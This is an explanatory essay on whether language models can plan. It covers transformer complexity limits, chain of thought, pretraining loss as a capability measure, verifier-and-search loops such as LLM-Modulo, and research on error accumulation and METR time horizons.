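Merrill and Sabharwal (2023) showed in *The Parallelism Tradeoff* that a transformer with a fixed number of layers and realistic numerical precision can solve in one pass only problems in a class called TC0. A circuit with a fixed number of layers of simple counting gates can solve these problems, however long the input. Suppose five parcels sit in five bays, and a list describes hundreds of swaps between bays. Working out where each parcel ends up is among the hardest problems in NC1, a class that contains TC0. Most theorists believe that NC1 also contains problems outside TC0. If they are right, no fixed transformer can answer correctly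 in a single pass for swap lists of every length.

A chain of thought removes this obstacle because the model can write down the arrangement after each swap and read it back for the next. In *The Expressive Power of Transformers with Chain of Thought* (2024), Merrill and Sabharwal proved that transformers can solve problems of this kind if the number of written steps grows in proportion to the length of the input. With a polynomial number of steps, transformers can solve exactly the problems in P, which are the ones an ordinary computer can solve in polynomial time. In *Towards Revealing the Mystery behind Chain of Thought* (2023), Feng, Zhang and colleagues proved that a network of fixed size can solve arithmetic problems and systems of linear equations by writing out the steps. To answer directly, a network of fixed depth would have to grow faster than any polynomial in the length of the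 input.

The gap between direct and written answers in these proofs depends on the assumption that TC0 is smaller than NC1, which the refutation of the Exponential Time Hypothesis doesn't affect. That hypothesis was about how long it takes to solve a much harder problem. Every problem in TC0 and NC1 can be solved in polynomial time, and the assumption is about how much of the work can be done in parallel.

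These results apply differently to following a plan and finding one. By writing out steps, a fixed network can trace what a long sequence of actions would do, provided it has the rules for what each action does. This is the predictive half of LeCun's loop. Written steps also let the network carry out any search that finishes in polynomial time, but neither they nor any other known method makes the hardest searches feasible.

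Training may fail to produce an ability that a network can represent. *Auto-Regressive Next-Token Predictors are Universal Learners* (Malach, 2023) shows that when the training texts include the intermediate steps, even a linear predictor, which is far simpler than a transformer, can learn any function that a computer can calculate efficiently. The whole calculation can be hard to learn as long as each step is easy. For example, suppose a learner must tell whether a hidden selection of bits in a long string contains an odd number of ones. If it sees only the strings and the answers, getting part of the selection right gives it almost no guidance. If it also sees the running result after each selected bit, it can learn the steps separately.

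Malach's positive theorem doesn't depend on any unproven assumption about complexity. The general contrasting claim, that some easily computed functions are infeasible to learn from inputs and answers alone, depends on cryptographic assumptions that no polynomial-time algorithm can solve certain problems. A faster but still superpolynomial algorithm for 3-SAT therefore doesn't refute those assumptions.

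The condition about intermediate steps matters a great deal in practice because people usually publish the plan they settled on without the ones they rejected. A delivery log might list "load, drive, unload", with no record of anyone considering "drive" first and realizing that the truck would arrive empty. Developers, including the K2 Team, now add worked reasoning to the training data, which brings it closer to what Malach's theorem requires. Without the intermediate steps, a network may never learn a solution it is able to represent. Bachmann and Nagarajan built a small path-finding task on which this happens.

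### Does a lower loss bring new abilities?

All real predictors are imperfect, so the practical question is what a model gains as its predictions improve. The average loss on a body of text splits into two parts:

loss = entropy of the text + the model's excess loss.

The entropy is the unpredictability that would remain even for a model that knew the true probabilities, and the excess is what a better model could still remove. If Sutskever is right, once a model has learned the simpler regularities, reducing the excess further should require it to work out plans and outcomes.

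Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, made an empirical case for this in OpenAI's *Perplexity and Intelligence*, published in November 2026. The company tracks its base models' loss, or log-perplexity, on its own code, which it keeps out of the training data. The loss was about 0.99 for GPT-3.5, which could hold a fluent conversation, and about 0.91 for GPT-4, which could use a chain of thought productively. Below 0.8, new abilities appeared in cybersecurity and mathematics, and a model at about 0.76 began to solve open mathematical problems that OpenAI had been posing to its models for more than a year.

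These small differences in loss compound over many tokens. In natural logarithms, a loss of 0.91 means that the model gives the correct token a typical probability of 40 percent, and a loss of 0.76 means 47 percent. Over 100 tokens, a model at 0.76 therefore gives the true text about three million times the probability that a model at 0.91 does.

Pachocki acknowledges that nobody could have known in advance which abilities would appear at which loss. He expects more "transformative capabilities" between 0.68 and 0.70 but says he doesn't know what they will be, which makes his forecast hard to disprove. In *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, thezvi argues that loss and ability both improve over time, along with almost everything else about the models, so the correlation between them doesn't show that one caused the other.

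The improvement has sped up abruptly. *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (Cotra, Denain and Cunningham, 2026), an analysis for the evaluation organisation METR, fits two straight lines to OpenAI's figures. Loss fell by about 0.022 a year from 2022 until February 2026 and by about 0.156 a year afterwards. Going from GPT-4's 0.91 to 0.76 would take nearly seven years at the earlier rate and about one year at the later rate.

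OpenAI attributes the change mostly to long-term research and investment in computing, with a smaller contribution from automation. In a forum post, *gw's Shortform*, gw (2026) suggests that two years of delayed pretraining work arrived all at once, after OpenAI had failed to scale up pretraining. If either account is right, the steep line may partly reflect catching up, and extending it years ahead would be a mistake. How fast loss falls also doesn't show how much ability improves.

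The slow years are more informative about that. OpenAI's loss barely moved between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, as thezvi points out, yet the models improved greatly, mainly through later training and the shift to reasoning models. The loss may also have hidden some progress, because OpenAI changed its tokeniser, the program that divides text into tokens, between GPT-4 and GPT-4o. If the new tokeniser divides the same code into fewer, longer tokens, each token is harder to predict, so the loss per token rises even when the model is no worse.

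Comparisons between models with the same tokeniser avoid this problem, and they also show large gains at a constant loss. Jared Kaplan, Anthropic's chief science officer, replied to Pachocki on 4 December. The Chinese technology site IT之家's *Anthropic 回应 OpenAI“AI 限速”倡议* reports Kaplan's figures, which set loss beside Anthropic's version of the Epoch Capabilities Index, a scale that combines many benchmarks:

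| Model | Pretraining loss | Capability score |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | about 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | about 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

The reasoning model o1 scored 15.5 points above GPT-4o, and o3 scored 22 points above it, with almost the same loss. Anthropic's models showed smaller gains, with Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet scoring 130, 133 and 140 while their losses hardly differed. A limit based on loss alone would have stopped GPT-4.5 before it stopped o3, which is more capable.

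The table also gives some support to Pachocki. Like GPT-4o, GPT-4.5 answers without first writing a long chain of thought, but it has a lower loss and scored 10 points higher. GPT-4.5 is the later model, so improvements in fine-tuning may account for some of those points. Still, the most likely explanation is that better prediction and reinforcement learning each add ability, and that the loss reflects only the gain from better prediction.

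Kaplan and Pachocki disagree less about loss as a measure of ability than their exchange suggests. Pachocki had proposed that AI companies agree on levels of loss that they won't pass until they can monitor their models better. In *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, Kaplan (2026) calls loss an excellent research tool that can forecast a model's strength after pretraining, but objects to using it to set limits, mainly because it doesn't depend on reinforcement learning. OpenAI had listed almost the same weakness, noting that chain-of-thought reasoning drastically increases ability without lowering perplexity. In Pachocki's view, though, pretraining creates abilities and later training draws them out. The figures can't confirm this, because they would look the same if reinforcement learning had created the new abilities.

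Average loss over all tokens is also a poor measure of planning. Suppose one token in 1,000 is a decision that depends on looking ahead, and a model's probability of making the right choice rises from 50 percent to 100 percent. Its loss on those tokens falls by 0.69, but its average loss falls by only 0.0007, less than a hundredth of the difference between GPT-3.5 and GPT-4. A model could therefore become a much better planner with almost no visible change in loss. It could also lower its loss considerably without planning any better, for example by learning how OpenAI's programmers name things in their code.

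OpenAI expects smaller improvements in loss to bring larger leaps in ability as loss approaches the unknown entropy of the text. That would happen if the easy tokens were already well predicted and most of the remaining loss above that entropy came from tokens that need hard reasoning. Testing this would require measuring loss separately on the tokens where a plan is decided. Kaplan gives one reason in his reply to expect some effect on those tokens. According to IT之家, he accepts that stronger pretrained models can do more of their reasoning internally, without writing it in the chain of thought.

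## The case for adding search, checkers and tools

Subbarao Kambhampati, who studies automated planning at Arizona State University, doubts that language models reason internally at all, but he would still use them for planning. *LLMs Can't Plan, But Can Help Planning in LLM-Modulo Frameworks* (Kambhampati, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) describes a language model as a huge, unreliable memory that does approximate retrieval, recalling and blending plans similar to the one required. The paper proposes using the model to generate candidate plans and other programs to check whether they are correct.

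As part of their evidence, Kambhampati and colleagues report that GPT-4 produced working plans for only about 12 percent of their test problems. It did worse when they disguised the names of actions and objects, which makes no difference to a conventional planner. They also think people mistake knowledge about plans for planning, a word they reserve for fitting the steps together so that none interferes with another. A model can list the right tasks for a wedding, but a workable plan also requires noticing that the caterer wants a final head count before the guests' replies are due.

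Like LeCun, they object that a language model spends the same amount of time on every token. They dismiss chains of thought as a change to the model's prompt or training, so their objection applies only to models that answer directly.

### The LLM-Modulo loop

Kambhampati and colleagues call their alternative LLM-Modulo. It works as follows:

1. The model receives the problem and proposes a complete plan.
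2. If necessary, the model rewrites the plan in the notation that the checking programs read.
3. Critics examine the plan. Hard critics test whether it is correct, and soft critics rate matters such as style.
4. If a critic objects, a controller combines the objections into a new prompt, and the model tries again.
5. The loop stops when every hard critic accepts the plan or the budget of attempts runs out.

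In the delivery example, the model might output the plan "drive, unload". A hard critic such as the program VAL would apply the plan's actions one by one under the problem's formal rules and report that "unload" fails because the package isn't in the truck. The next prompt would include that error.

The loop outputs only plans that pass the hard critics' checks, but it depends on the model to propose a correct one. People help write the rules for each kind of problem and clarify the goal. Kambhampati and colleagues keep them out of the loop itself because someone who keeps prompting until the answer looks right may be supplying the answer, as questioners did for Clever Hans, a horse that seemed to do arithmetic.

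When VAL checked the model's plans and returned feedback for up to 15 rounds, success rose to 82 percent in Blocksworld, where the task is to restack blocks, and to 70 percent on delivery problems. Success reached only about 10 percent in Mystery Blocksworld, the same task with disguised names, because the model rarely produced a plausible plan.

*Robust Planning with Compound LLM Architectures* (Gundawar, Valmeekam and colleagues, 2024) tested the loop on four scheduling tasks with a limit of ten rounds. The table shows the percentage of problems solved.

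| Task | GPT-4o alone | GPT-4o with critics | Claude 3.5 Sonnet alone | Claude 3.5 Sonnet with critics |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Travel itineraries | 8.3 | 23.9 | 4.4 | 25.0 |
| Multi-city trips | 3.4 | 40.0 | 39.4 | 47.0 |
| Meeting friends | 49.1 | 59.8 | 57.1 | 69.5 |
| Calendar scheduling | 56.1 | 83.3 | 72.9 | 88.8 |

The critics were the benchmarks' own scoring code, so the models in effect had ten attempts with feedback on their mistakes. That's a fair advantage if the user will have such a checker too. Critics written by GPT-4-Turbo worked equally well after small corrections. But on the hardest trips, with ten cities, GPT-4o solved only 6 of 200 problems even with the critics. On calendar scheduling, the smaller GPT-4o-mini's success rose from 61.6 to 87.4 percent when Gundawar and colleagues asked it for several candidate schedules in each round.

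### Can a model check its own plan?

If a model could check its own answers, the loop would need no outside checker. This seems plausible because checking a solution is often easier than finding one, but Kambhampati's group objects that this difference shouldn't matter for a system that retrieves its answers instead of computing them.

Stechly, Valmeekam and Kambhampati (2024) tested this in *On the Self-Verification Limitations of Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-4 100 problems of each of four types: combining four numbers to make 24, colouring a graph so that no two connected points share a colour, Blocksworld and Mystery Blocksworld. In one version of the loop, GPT-4 criticised its own answers. In another, a reliable program checked them and reported the first error. They also asked GPT-4 the same question up to 15 times, with no feedback, until the program accepted an answer. The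 results are the percentages of problems solved.

| Task | One answer | GPT-4 as critic | Program as critic | 15 guesses and a program |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Make 24 | 5 | 3 | 38 | 28 |
| Graph colouring | 16 | 2 | 37 | 40 |
| Blocksworld | 40 | 55 | 87 | 68 |
| Mystery Blocksworld | 4 | 0 | 8 | 9 |

Self-criticism lowered the score on three of the four tasks. To see how, let p be the share of proposals that are correct, a the probability that the critic accepts a correct one, and b the probability that it accepts a wrong one. If these stay the same in every round, the share of accepted answers that are correct is

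pa / (pa + (1 − p)b).

Checking answers with a model raises the share that are correct only if the model accepts correct answers more often than wrong ones. In a test on 500 graph colourings, GPT-4 accepted 5 of the 118 correct ones (4.2 percent) and 25 of the 382 wrong ones (6.5 percent). If 16 percent of proposed colourings were correct, only about 11 percent of the ones it accepted would be. In Blocksworld, GPT-4 accepted 85 percent of correct plans and 19 percent of wrong ones, and its criticism helped.

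Stechly and colleagues conclude that most of the benefit comes from having many guesses and a reliable checker, regardless of what the feedback contains. Their results support this for three tasks. In Blocksworld, however, accuracy was 87 percent when the checker reported the first error and 60 percent when it reported only that the plan was wrong.

Later work suggests that GPT-4's failures as a critic had a lot to do with how researchers prompted it. In *Enhancing LLM Planning Capabilities through Intrinsic Self-Critique*, Bohnet, Kamienny and colleagues (2025) had Google's Gemini 1.5 Pro go through its plan one action at a time, test whether the action's conditions held and write down the resulting state. Its success rate in Blocksworld rose from 49.8 to 85.5 percent, and to 89.3 percent when five separate critiques voted. With VAL as the critic, it would have reached 91.5 percent. On slightly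 larger problems, the full instructions raised success from about 56 to 79.5 percent. Without the instruction to verify each action, it reached only 57.5 percent. This fits the theory that a transformer needs to write down intermediate states to follow a long sequence of actions.

The claim that language models can't verify plans was therefore already too strong for the October 2024 models that Bohnet and colleagues used. But the most common error was accepting a bad plan, so a model's approval doesn't guarantee that a plan works. Gemma 2, a smaller model, gained nothing from self-criticism in Blocksworld.

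The evidence on newer models is less direct. *Governance Records as Supervision* (2026), a study of how models repair structured workflows, reports diagnostics consistent with the view that self-correction is limited without a reliable outside signal. *On the Ability of Transformers to Verify Plans* (2026) shows that training can help models verify plans. Small networks trained on next-token prediction learned to end each plan of 11 to 100 actions with the verdict "correct" or "incorrect". In some domains they stayed accurate on longer plans with more objects, but their accuracy fell in a variant of one domain.

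### A search tree outside the model

Unlike an LLM-Modulo critic, which examines finished plans, a tree search can abandon a plan that starts badly before the model completes it. Schultz, Adamek and colleagues (2024) built a tree-search system at Google DeepMind, described in *Mastering Board Games by External and Internal Planning with Language Models*. They trained a 2.7-billion-parameter transformer only on text records of chess and other board games. Given a position and a move, the model outputs the next position, the legal moves there and an estimate of the chance of winning after each of those moves.

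A separate program uses these answers to search:

1. It starts from the current position and follows moves that look promising or that it has rarely tried, until it reaches a new position.
2. It asks the model for the legal moves in that position and their values.
3. It passes the best value back along the path and updates its estimate of each move on the way.
4. After a fixed number of these simulations, it plays the move it has tried most often.

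The program guides the choice in step 1 by dividing 95 percent of its initial preference among the model's five highest-rated moves and spreading the remaining 5 percent evenly over all legal moves. It may therefore still consider a sacrifice that the model rates poorly.

The model had an estimated chess rating of 2923 without search, 2988 with 100 simulations per move, and 3209 with 2,000. The 286-point gap between the lowest and highest ratings means that the stronger player should score about 84 percent, counting a draw as half a win. The largest search was slow, taking about 12 minutes per move.

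The system didn't consult a chess engine during play. On randomly generated boards unlike those in real games, the model gave the correct next position 99.6 percent of the time. So in chess, a network trained on text can serve as the world model in a planning loop like LeCun's. But the move values in the model's training data came from the chess engine Stockfish, and few practical problems have such a good source of training data.

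### Search written into the chain of thought

Schultz and colleagues then removed the outside program and trained the model to reproduce search trees written as text, with each branch followed by the values passed back from it. The trees were up to three moves deep, with two to five moves at each point. Given a position and the desired tree size, the model wrote out the search and chose a move in one continuous answer.

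In a sample of 5,980 positions, the tree had the requested shape 99.6 percent of the time. The model played better as the researchers allowed larger trees. In one position, it initially rated a move to d6 best. After exploring its top three moves one step further, it identified a capture on g6 as the only winning move.

A language model that produces its answer one token at a time has learned to compare possible futures before it chooses, although LeCun says that a "pure" language model contains no search. The model learned to do this from texts that contained the search, which is the favourable case in Malach's theorem about intermediate steps. Reasoning models may instead acquire search through reinforcement learning.

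### Planners and proof checkers as tools

Another option is to leave the search to a program that already does it well. *Can LLM-Reasoning Models Replace Classical Planning?* (Goebel and Zips, 2025) compared nine language models with the planner Fast Downward on 93 problems, such as mixing drinks and tidying a house. Fast Downward solved 97.8 percent of them, while the best language models of early 2025 solved 63.4 percent. But the planner needs a formal description of the problem, which usually takes an expert to write.

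In *End-to-end PDDL Planning with Hardcoded and Dynamic Agents* (La Malfa, Zhu and colleagues, 2025), a language model turns a description in ordinary language into PDDL, a formal planning language, and a planner such as Fast Downward searches for a plan. A validator reports errors, and other copies of the model repair the syntax or restore missing constraints, for up to four rounds. Finally, a model translates the plan back into ordinary language.

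The current version of the study includes models from 2026. On four sets of planning problems, GPT-5.4 alone solved between 7 and 49 percent. With the planner, it solved 90 percent of one set and all of the other three. Gemini-3-flash solved about 97 percent with or without the planner. On long versions of the warehouse puzzle Sokoban, adding the planner lowered success from 76 to 68 percent for Gemini-3-flash and from 78 to 20 percent for the older Gemini-2.5-flash. So a planner can make up for a model's weakness at search, but it adds little to a model that already solves the problems, and translating the task for the planner can introduce errors.

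Lean is a comparable tool for mathematicians, a language in which a computer checks every step of a proof. *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* (2026) describes how AlphaProof combines these checks with a tree search, in which a network estimates how promising each unfinished proof is. AlphaProof and the geometry system AlphaGeometry 2 together reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. *Aristotle* (2025) reports that a system reached gold-medal level on the 2025 problems by also drafting informal arguments and turning them into lemmas for Lean to check.

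Google DeepMind's AlphaEvolve applies the idea to computer programs. According to *Adapting AlphaEvolve to Optimize Fully Homomorphic Encryption on TPUs* (2026), a person supplies a starting program and an evaluator that scores results. Language models propose changes, and the system runs each new version and stores the best ones in a database, which it draws on for the next round. Running the program shows whether a change works, so the model doesn't have to predict it.

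### Who is doing the planning?

Kambhampati and colleagues would credit the model with the ideas and the checker with the plan. They also distinguish planning from acting. An agent that books a truck through a web service has acted, but its sequence of actions may still not get the package to London. Stechly and colleagues' results favour this division of credit, since GPT-4 solved more problems when it could guess repeatedly, even though it learned nothing from its failures.

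But a checker can't select a plan that the model hasn't generated. Suppose a problem needs 20 steps with three choices at each, and only one of the roughly 3.5 billion possible sequences works. Fifteen random guesses would almost certainly all fail, however good the checker. The quality of the guesses also explains why GPT-4o-mini solved 12 percent of the multi-city trips and Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 47 percent with identical critics. *Scientific Algorithm Discovery by Augmenting AlphaEvolve with Deep Research* (2025) finds that a lack of good ideas can also limit such systems on broader scientific problems.

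People also plan with notes, calculators and tests, and nobody concludes that the notebook did the planning. Kambhampati and colleagues provide an example themselves. In NASA mission planning, human and automated critics each examine a proposed plan and say whether they object. The engineers who drafted it still count as planners. This comparison works best when the model, like an engineer, does much of the predicting and judging itself, and the systems differ a great deal in that respect:

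| System | Proposes | Predicts results | Directs the search | Judges |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| LLM-Modulo with VAL | model | VAL | fixed loop | VAL |
| Schultz and colleagues, external search | model | model | program | model |
| Schultz and colleagues, internal search | model | model | model | model |
| La Malfa and colleagues | planner | planner, using the model's rules | planner | planner, using the model's goal |
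| AlphaEvolve | model | computer that runs the code | program | user's evaluator |

If planning means working out which actions lead to a goal, the board-game model with internal search plans by itself. In La Malfa and colleagues' system, the language model describes what actions do, and Fast Downward finds the sequence. This difference matters for predicting how a model will perform without the outside program, though it may not matter to someone who only wants the package delivered. Success with VAL is poor evidence that the same model could manage without it.

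### Problems without a reliable checker

A checker guarantees only the properties it checks. VAL, for instance, would accept the plan that discards the other customer's parcel. La Malfa and colleagues' planner has a further weakness, because its rules come from a language model's translation of the problem. If the translation omits the fuel limit, the planner may return a plan that satisfies the rules but leaves the truck stranded.

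Writing a good checker can take longer than using it. *Intentmaking and Sensemaking* (2026) reports that experts using AlphaEvolve spent many months discovering the hidden constraints they had to specify to guide it towards valid solutions, even though they were working on problems that a program could score.

When nobody supplies the rules, a system can try to infer them. *Tycho* (2026) describes an agent that plays ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games, by writing a program that models the game. The agent replays past moves through the program, compares the predictions with what happened, and uses the program to search for a route to the end of the level. It also records what it expects after each move so it can detect when the game departs from its predictions. A program that reproduces every past move can still be wrong about an action the agent has never tried.

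*As Expected?* (2026) also relies on comparing expectations with results. The language model Qwen3.6-Flash predicts what an action should do, then checks afterward whether the observation matches. A mismatch stops the plan before the error spreads. Because the check comes after the action, it works for a robot that can pick up a dropped cup but is too late for mistakes that can't be undone.

For many everyday plans, the only available judge is another language model. When La Malfa and colleagues had GPT-5-mini grade the same GPT-5.4 answers three times against reference solutions, the success rate on one task varied by 12 percentage points. They also found errors in the reference solutions, including calendar problems that had several valid answers but only one marked as correct.

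Kambhampati and colleagues accept language models as soft critics, which judge style and preferences but offer no guarantees. Stechly and colleagues expect real applications to combine many partial critics and to treat their agreement as verification. For the dispatcher who wants to keep a customer, partial critics could check a plan's cost, dates and legality, but none could confirm that the customer will stay. Schultz and colleagues say that how to build good value functions is an open question even for general conversation.

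## Do errors accumulate until long plans fail?

At a debate at New York University in March 2023, LeCun argued that autoregressive language models are doomed, because every token is another chance to go wrong. Suppose each token has a probability e of taking the answer outside the set of correct answers, and no later token can bring it back. An answer of n tokens is then correct with probability

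P(correct) = (1 − e)^n.

If e is 0.01, this comes to about 13 percent for 200 tokens and about 1 in 23,000 for 1,000 tokens. Halving the error rate only doubles the length a model can reach with the same chance of success, so LeCun concluded that the models need a major redesign.

In *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, Miranda (2026) accepts the algebra but questions its assumptions that the error rate is the same at every token, that errors are independent, and that mistakes are permanent.

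The first assumption matters more than the second. If e_t is the probability of an error at token t when all earlier tokens are right, the chance of a flawless answer is exactly (1 − e_1) × (1 − e_2) × … × (1 − e_n), whether or not errors are independent. This product shrinks exponentially only if the error rates stay above some fixed level on average, and for most tokens the error rate is almost zero. After "The truck drives to Lon", any competent model adds "don". If only 10 of the 200 tokens involve a real decision, and the model gets each of those wrong 1 percent of the time, the whole answer is right about 90 percent of the time.

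### If the model can recover

Whether a mistake is permanent depends partly on what counts as a correct answer. If every sentence must be true, a later correction can't make the answer correct. But when only the final total matters, the chain of thought can include a wrong total as long as the model then corrects it.

A simple model of recovery has two states, on track and off track. At each step, a system that is on track goes wrong with probability e, and a system that is off track recovers with probability r. If p_t is the chance of being on track after t steps, then

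p_(t+1) = (1 − e) × p_t + r × (1 − p_t).

The probability of being on track settles at r / (r + e), where r is the recovery rate and e is the error rate. With an error rate of 0.01 and a recovery rate of 0.2, the system is on track 0.2 / 0.21, or about 95 percent, of the time. A system that starts on track has a 96 percent chance of being on track after 10 steps and a 95 percent chance after 200 or 20,000. An average lapse lasts five steps.

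Recovering from mistakes helps when only the final result matters, as with a program that has to run or a proof that has to be valid. It doesn't make a flawless run more likely, so the chance of completing 200 steps without a mistake is still 13 percent. It also doesn't help with mistakes that can't be undone, like leaving Paris without the package when the truck has fuel for only one crossing. If each step also has a 0.05 percent chance of such a mistake, the chance of avoiding one still falls exponentially, though more slowly than the chance of a flawless run. It is about 90 percent over 200 steps and 37 percent over 2,000.

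The recovery rate of 0.2 is also an assumption, and it would be much lower for a system that rarely notices its mistakes. Razied, a commenter whose defence of LeCun appears in the LessWrong post *Contra LeCun on “Autoregressive LLMs are doomed”*, expects language models to recover badly. They learn from text written by people, and chess books don't contain claims that White captured the queen when the queen is still on the board. Once a model has made such a mistake, it has to continue a text unlike those it learned from, and it tends to treat the mistake as true. Razied thinks teaching a model to recover would take a collection of its mistakes and their corrections many times larger than the internet.

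Another commenter replied that models already revise wrong answers in their chains of thought, so the chance of error can fall as a text gets longer. Razied accepted this for factual errors but argued that if a model's probabilities differ at all from those of real text, its output becomes exponentially less typical as it gets longer. That's true, but atypical text can still be correct. A delivery plan works just as well if it says "lorry" where most writers say "truck".

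Reinforcement learning also weakens Razied's point about data, because the model trains on its own attempts, including its mistakes. Miranda therefore thinks the useful comparison is between language models with and without a verifier that lets them backtrack. Miranda proposes measuring success at many plan lengths to see whether LeCun's curve or the recovery model fits better.

### Following a plan that someone else made

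Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, use LeCun's algebra to make a more optimistic point. If a model gets each step right with probability p, the longest task it can finish with probability s has about

H = ln(s) / ln(p)

steps. For an even chance of success, a model that is right 99 percent of the time can manage 69 steps. At 99.9 percent it can manage 693, and at 99.99 percent about 6,900. A gain of less than one percentage point would hardly show on a test of single steps, yet it makes the possible task ten times as long.

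The researchers then measured how well models carry out a plan they are given. They gave each model a dictionary that assigned whole numbers from −99 to 99 to common five-letter words. In every turn, the model received one or more words, looked up their values and added them to a running total. Nearly all the models got the first step right almost every time. But when the open model Qwen3-32B had to answer without thinking first, it made a mistake within 15 turns in more than half of its runs. With a constant accuracy of 99 percent per turn, it would have taken 69 turns for more than half of the runs to contain a mistake.

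Sinha and colleagues investigated why accuracy fell by replacing the models' earlier answers with histories that contained a chosen share of errors. The models did worse at turn 100 when the history contained more errors. Models with more than 200 billion parameters were still almost perfect at turn 100 when the history had no errors, but errors lowered their accuracy too. This confirms part of Razied's account. Copying earlier errors can't explain a model's first mistake, but it does make recovery harder.

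Qwen3's thinking versions, trained with reinforcement learning, didn't have this weakness. Their accuracy at turn 100 stayed stable even when every earlier answer was wrong. Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may have led the models to produce successful answers instead of likely continuations. Another possible reason is that the program deletes the reasoning from earlier turns, so the model starts each turn afresh. Removing old turns also helped models that don't think before answering, which at least partly supports the second explanation.

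In the last test, the models received all the words at once. Without a chain of thought, even very large models such as DeepSeek-V3 couldn't reliably add more than six numbers. With one, the best models of 2025 reached the lengths below at 80 percent accuracy. The last column gives the error rate the formula implies if every step is equally likely to fail.

| Model | Steps | Implied errors |
|---|---|---|
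| GPT-5 | 2,176 | 1 in 9,800 steps |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 | 1 in 1,900 |
| Grok 4 | 384 | 1 in 1,700 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 | 1 in 540 |

All four write their answers token by token, so that format can't explain the eighteenfold gap between the first and the last. Adding numbers is an easy case, though.

Exponential decline in success is still common. *How Fast Do Agents Rot?* (2026) analyses 10,664 runs and finds that a constant failure rate per step gives the best fit in 28 of 36 combinations of model and task. In the other eight, success stayed high up to some length and then dropped sharply. The steepness of the decline depended almost as much on the structure of the task as on the model.

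### Half-lives and time horizons

METR measures a task's length by how long it takes a skilled person. A model's 50 percent time horizon is the task length at which it succeeds half the time. Thomas Kwa and colleagues introduced this measure in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025). They found that horizons had been doubling about every seven months, and that models' 80 percent horizons were four to six times shorter than their 50 percent horizons.

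Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, proposed that an agent has the same chance of failing in each minute that a task would take a human. This is LeCun's formula with minutes in place of tokens. The agent's 50 percent horizon, the task length at which it succeeds half the time, is then a half-life. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a horizon of 59 minutes, so it should succeed on about a quarter of two-hour tasks and an eighth of three-hour ones. Ord's model predicts an 80 percent horizon of 19 minutes, and METR's estimate was 15. Ord took the fit as indirect evidence that long tasks consist of many subtasks, that failing any one of them fails the whole task, and that agents recover poorly from mistakes.

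In February 2026 Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On*, gave up the constant rate. Gus Hamilton had fitted a more flexible curve to the same kind of data,

P(success) = exp(−(t/λ)^k),

where t is the length of the task, λ sets the scale and k the shape. If k is 1, the failure rate is constant, and if k is below 1, it falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates were about 0.6 for AI agents and 0.37 for people. At twice its 50 percent horizon, an agent with a k of 0.6 succeeds 35 percent of the time instead of 25.

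The same curve implies a much shorter horizon at high reliability than a constant failure rate does. For an agent with a 50 percent horizon of ten hours, a constant failure rate implies a 99 percent horizon of almost nine minutes, whereas a k of 0.6 implies about 31 seconds. METR's curve fits slightly better than Hamilton's and puts the 99 percent horizon 20 times longer, so Ord considers these figures deeply uncertain.

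*Within-task hazards of AI agents* (Zhao, 2026) shows that a mixture of easy and hard tasks can produce a falling failure rate even if agents don't recover from errors. Suppose an agent gets through each hour of an easy task with probability 0.9 and each hour of a hard one with probability 0.1, and half the tasks are of each kind. It completes 50 percent of one-hour tasks and 41 percent of two-hour tasks. If all tasks had the same constant failure rate, it would complete only 25 percent of the two-hour tasks. The agent therefore seems to improve as it works, but its failure rate never changes within a task, and most of the two-hour tasks it completes are easy ones.

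Repeated attempts at the same task can distinguish between the two explanations. In this example, two attempts at a one-hour task both succeed 41 percent of the time, exactly as often as one attempt at a two-hour task. If the failure rate fell within tasks, the single long attempt would succeed more often than the pair. Zhao found that it succeeded less often for five frontier models in METR's original data, which suggests that the failure rate rises. In the newer data, the result depends on how METR obtained the human times. Zhao also assumes that attempts are independent and that a two-hour task is like a one-hour task continued, which the data can't confirm. METR's curves therefore give no good evidence that models recover within a task, even though the models handle longer tasks than they used to.

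According to the writer Ramez Naam in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, METR's 80 percent horizon rose from 15 minutes with Claude 3.7 Sonnet to four hours with Claude Mythos Preview a year later, in early 2026. Benjamin Todd, founder of the organisation 80,000 Hours, used Anthropic's capability index to estimate that the strongest available models can complete tasks of 30 to 40 hours.

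Estimates at that length rest on little direct measurement. In its January task set, METR (2026) measured human times for only 5 of the 31 tasks longer than eight hours and estimated the others. In a November update on METR's evaluations of public models, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) wrote that these capabilities are getting harder to measure.

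*Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that the doubling time changed by less than 10 percent under every variation tested. However, the horizons themselves would shift by a factor of 2.3 if the measured times people take on tasks had a systematic error as large as the differences between people. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that tasks that take people 2 minutes are almost as hard for AI as tasks that take them 30 minutes, so going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 minutes is much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

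Models manage much shorter tasks in everyday work. Naam calculates from the companies' own data that models reach 80 percent success on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and 16 minutes at OpenAI. The OpenAI figure includes an upward adjustment for ambiguous requests and faulty tools. Accumulated errors may not explain the gap. METR's tasks have clear instructions and automatic scoring, while a colleague's request may leave out what they want, and an agent that misunderstands the request will fail even if it carries out every step of its plan correctly.

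### The Tower of Hanoi dispute

The best-known argument about long plans concerns the Tower of Hanoi, a puzzle with three pegs and a stack of disks. The player must move the stack to another peg, one disk at a time, without placing a larger disk on a smaller one. The shortest solution for n disks takes 2^n − 1 moves, which is 7 for three disks and 1,023 for ten.

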